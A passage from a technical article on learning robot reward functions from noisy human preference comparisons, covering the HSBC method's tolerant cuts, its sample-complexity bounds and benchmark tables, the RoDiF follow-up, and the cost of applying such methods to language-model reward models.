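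Two earlier examples, which replace comparisons with trips that the owner accepts or rejects, show why both terms matter. If the unknown is a noise limit and trips are spread evenly by loudness, the limits that are wrong about a share ρ of trips lie just above or below the true one. Together they disagree about a share 2ρ, so ζ is 2. If the unknown is which of 100 flower beds the owner minds the robot crossing, each wrong candidate is wrong about two beds, a share of 0.02. But together the candidates disagree about all 100 beds, so ζ is 1/0.02 = 50. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

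In the proof, each batch is large enough to halve the share of comparisons on which the surviving candidates disagree. Lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes only three or four more batches. With randomly chosen comparisons, the usual bound would rise about tenfold.

The formula is of little practical use for large networks, whose VC dimension is usually at least comparable to their number of weights. Even a VC dimension of 10,000 would require batches of many thousands of comparisons, but the tests used batches of ten and at most 1,500 answers in total. The tests must have succeeded partly because of features the bound ignores, probably including the tendency of gradient training to find fairly simple functions. Xie and colleagues also don't estimate ζ for their networks.

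The bound also covers only the number of answers and leaves out the computation needed to find consistent networks. It applies to how often a network ranks comparisons wrongly under a fixed distribution, but a robot keeps producing new kinds of trajectory as it learns. There is no corresponding bound for false answers. Xie and colleagues expect a larger γ to require more questions, because each cut removes less, but they don't calculate how many more.

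### HSBC against an ordinary ensemble

The tests covered six simulated tasks. Three were standard control problems, in which a cart had to swing up a pole, a two-legged walker had to walk, and a humanoid had to stand up from the floor. A robot hand had to turn a cube in one task and a model bunny in another, and a four-legged robot had to stand on its back legs. A program took the person's place and ranked segments by their true total reward. A random selection of its answers in each batch was then reversed.

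The baseline learned its reward as in PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from comparisons. It trained three networks with the Bradley–Terry model and planned on their average in the same way. Each pair of scores in the table lists the baseline first and HSBC second, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative.

| Task | Planning with the true reward | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
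|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 148.6 | 143.3 / 137.8 | 101.4 / 137.0 | 52.3 / 130.7 | 42.8 / 111.3 |
| Walker | 472.9 | 444.4 / 459.4 | 421.2 / 441.4 | 401.8 / 447.1 | 277.0 / 417.2 |
| Humanoid | 210.1 | 107.0 / 134.7 | 85.6 / 148.0 | 84.2 / 117.9 | 69.3 / 106.5 |
| Hand, cube | −0.14 | −0.28 / −0.20 | – | −0.36 / −0.24 | – |
| Hand, bunny | −0.16 | −0.35 / −0.22 | – | −0.40 / −0.24 | – |
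| Four-legged robot | −31 | −62 / −44 | – | −101 / −76 | – |

Without errors, the two methods were close on the first two tasks. The baseline led on the cart and pole, but by less than the typical variation between runs. HSBC led everywhere else, and its advantage on the cart and pole became very large once some answers were false. On the walker with 30% errors, its runs also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 12 compared with 62 for the baseline. Neither method did well on the humanoid, where even HSBC's best score was well below the score achieved with the true reward.

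Comparing scores across a row is less reliable because the runs with 20% errors used between a third and three-fifths more batches than the error-free ones, for example 120 instead of 80 on the walker. The extra batches may have hidden some of the damage from the errors. In the hand tasks, the researchers also added a manually written reward for keeping the fingers near the object, so the networks didn't have to learn everything from comparisons.

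HSBC and the baseline differed in more than how they treated false answers, since HSBC had 16 networks and the baseline had three. The baseline also used the plain Bradley–Terry formula, without the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had included in 2017. This makes it a rather weak point of comparison for a test of false answers. *RIME* (2024) presents a method for noisy comparisons that filters out answers that are probably false. Xie and colleagues discuss this approach in their February 2025 preprint but don't test it.

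Another experiment on the walker gives better evidence that the tolerance itself matters. With 20% errors, changing only γ, to 0, significantly reduced performance. Raising γ to 30% made little difference, so a moderate overestimate seems safe on this task. In the main tests, however, γ was set to the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice.

The right γ may also be higher than a person's usual error rate, because HSBC asks about pairs on which its networks disagree, and people may often find these pairs hard to judge. The simulated mistakes were random, as they were in the tests by Coste and colleagues.

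### Cautious cuts but ordinary planning

HSBC removes objectives cautiously, but it then acts on the average of those that remain. If r1, r2 and r3 were its networks, their average would favour Fast, and the robot would drive through the flower bed even though r3 was still in the set. The experiments therefore show that tolerant cuts can help a machine learn a good average reward, but they don't test whether keeping many objectives makes its behaviour safer.

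The planner could use the lowest score or the largest regret instead, which would take fairly little computation with 16 networks. But the cuts constrain only the order of trajectories, so a worst-case planner would have the same trouble with constants and scaling as it does with a list of candidates. HSBC limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, which prevents extreme values but doesn't put the networks on a common scale.

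### Follow-ups in 2026

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies tolerant cuts directly to a robot's policy, without learning a reward. It starts with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions over several steps, and uses comparisons to steer it towards one way of doing a task. For example, a robot arm that can pass obstacles on either side might learn to pass them on the left. The table gives the share of attempts that followed the preferred way.

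| Task | Before | No false labels | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

The results held up well as the number of false labels increased, though the improvement on sorting was small to begin with. Standard DPO did about as well without false labels but deteriorated more as they increased. On the sorting, aligning and stacking tasks, Vatsa and colleagues kept γ at 0.45 whatever the true error rate, which is stronger evidence than the HSBC tests that the method can work without knowing that rate. On the obstacle task with 20% false labels, however, they found that a γ of 0.8 made the method too conservative, and it discarded valid but imperfect trajectories.

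RoDiF counts votes over the whole dataset instead of batch by batch, so a run of mistakes does less harm. It also adds the assumption that each step of a preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching step of the rejected one. A good trajectory with one bad step would produce some false votes even if the person judged it correctly. RoDiF uses the tolerant cut, but it returns a single policy instead of keeping a set of objectives.

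Other recent work keeps exact sets, but only for linear rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) narrows a polytope of weights with each comparison, and notes that its geometric tools are "only sensible in a linear setting". When the person's answers are assumed to be free of error, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits the weights by linear programming and measures disagreement among the reward functions that remain consistent with the answers. When the answers are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, it measures how much an ensemble's predictions vary.

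### Costs and guarantees compared

| | Exact set | Sampled consistent set (HSBC) | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A list of candidates, or a description such as inequalities | All the answers and 16 networks | All the answers and often three to five networks |
| Computation | Light for polytopes, but can grow very quickly for programs | Refit every network to all the cuts after each batch, then filter | Refit every network, with no filter |
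| Questions | About log₂ N for N candidates, if questions split them evenly | 300 to 1,500 in the tests | Similar numbers in the same tests |
| Coverage | Every consistent objective in the class | 16 networks that may resemble each other | A few networks that need not fit every answer |
| Does the true objective survive? | Yes, if it was in the class and all answers are correct | Yes in the underlying set, if false answers stay within γ, but it may not be in the sample | No guarantee |

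The set in HSBC is as well defined as a polytope, because the stored answers determine exactly which networks belong to it. But the machine can no longer examine the whole set before it acts. For a polytope, one linear program can establish that an action beats the default under every candidate. HSBC can only check that the action beats the default under the networks it found, so the unanimity rule's guarantee no longer holds.

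Memory and computing time were manageable in these tests. Sixteen of the smallest networks contain about 2.1 million weights in total. Checking all sixteen networks against 1,200 comparisons of 50-step segments takes about 1.9 million small-network evaluations.

Storing and checking the full set would take far more memory and computation with language models, which neither Xie and colleagues nor Vatsa and colleagues tested. Sixteen reward models with 7 billion weights each would have 112 billion weights, which take up 224 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training would need more memory. Checking all 16 models once against 46,000 comparisons, the number of instructions in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, would require about 1.5 million scores, since each model must score two responses per comparison.

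Getting a varied sample would also be difficult. HSBC relies on different starting points, but reward models usually start from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models tend to overrate the same responses. The machine could instead search for a consistent reward model that gives a low score to the response it plans to give, much as Xu and colleagues do when they train a pessimistic one. If it found one, it could ask a person about that specific disagreement. A failed search wouldn't rule out such a model, because a gradient search doesn't cover the whole set.
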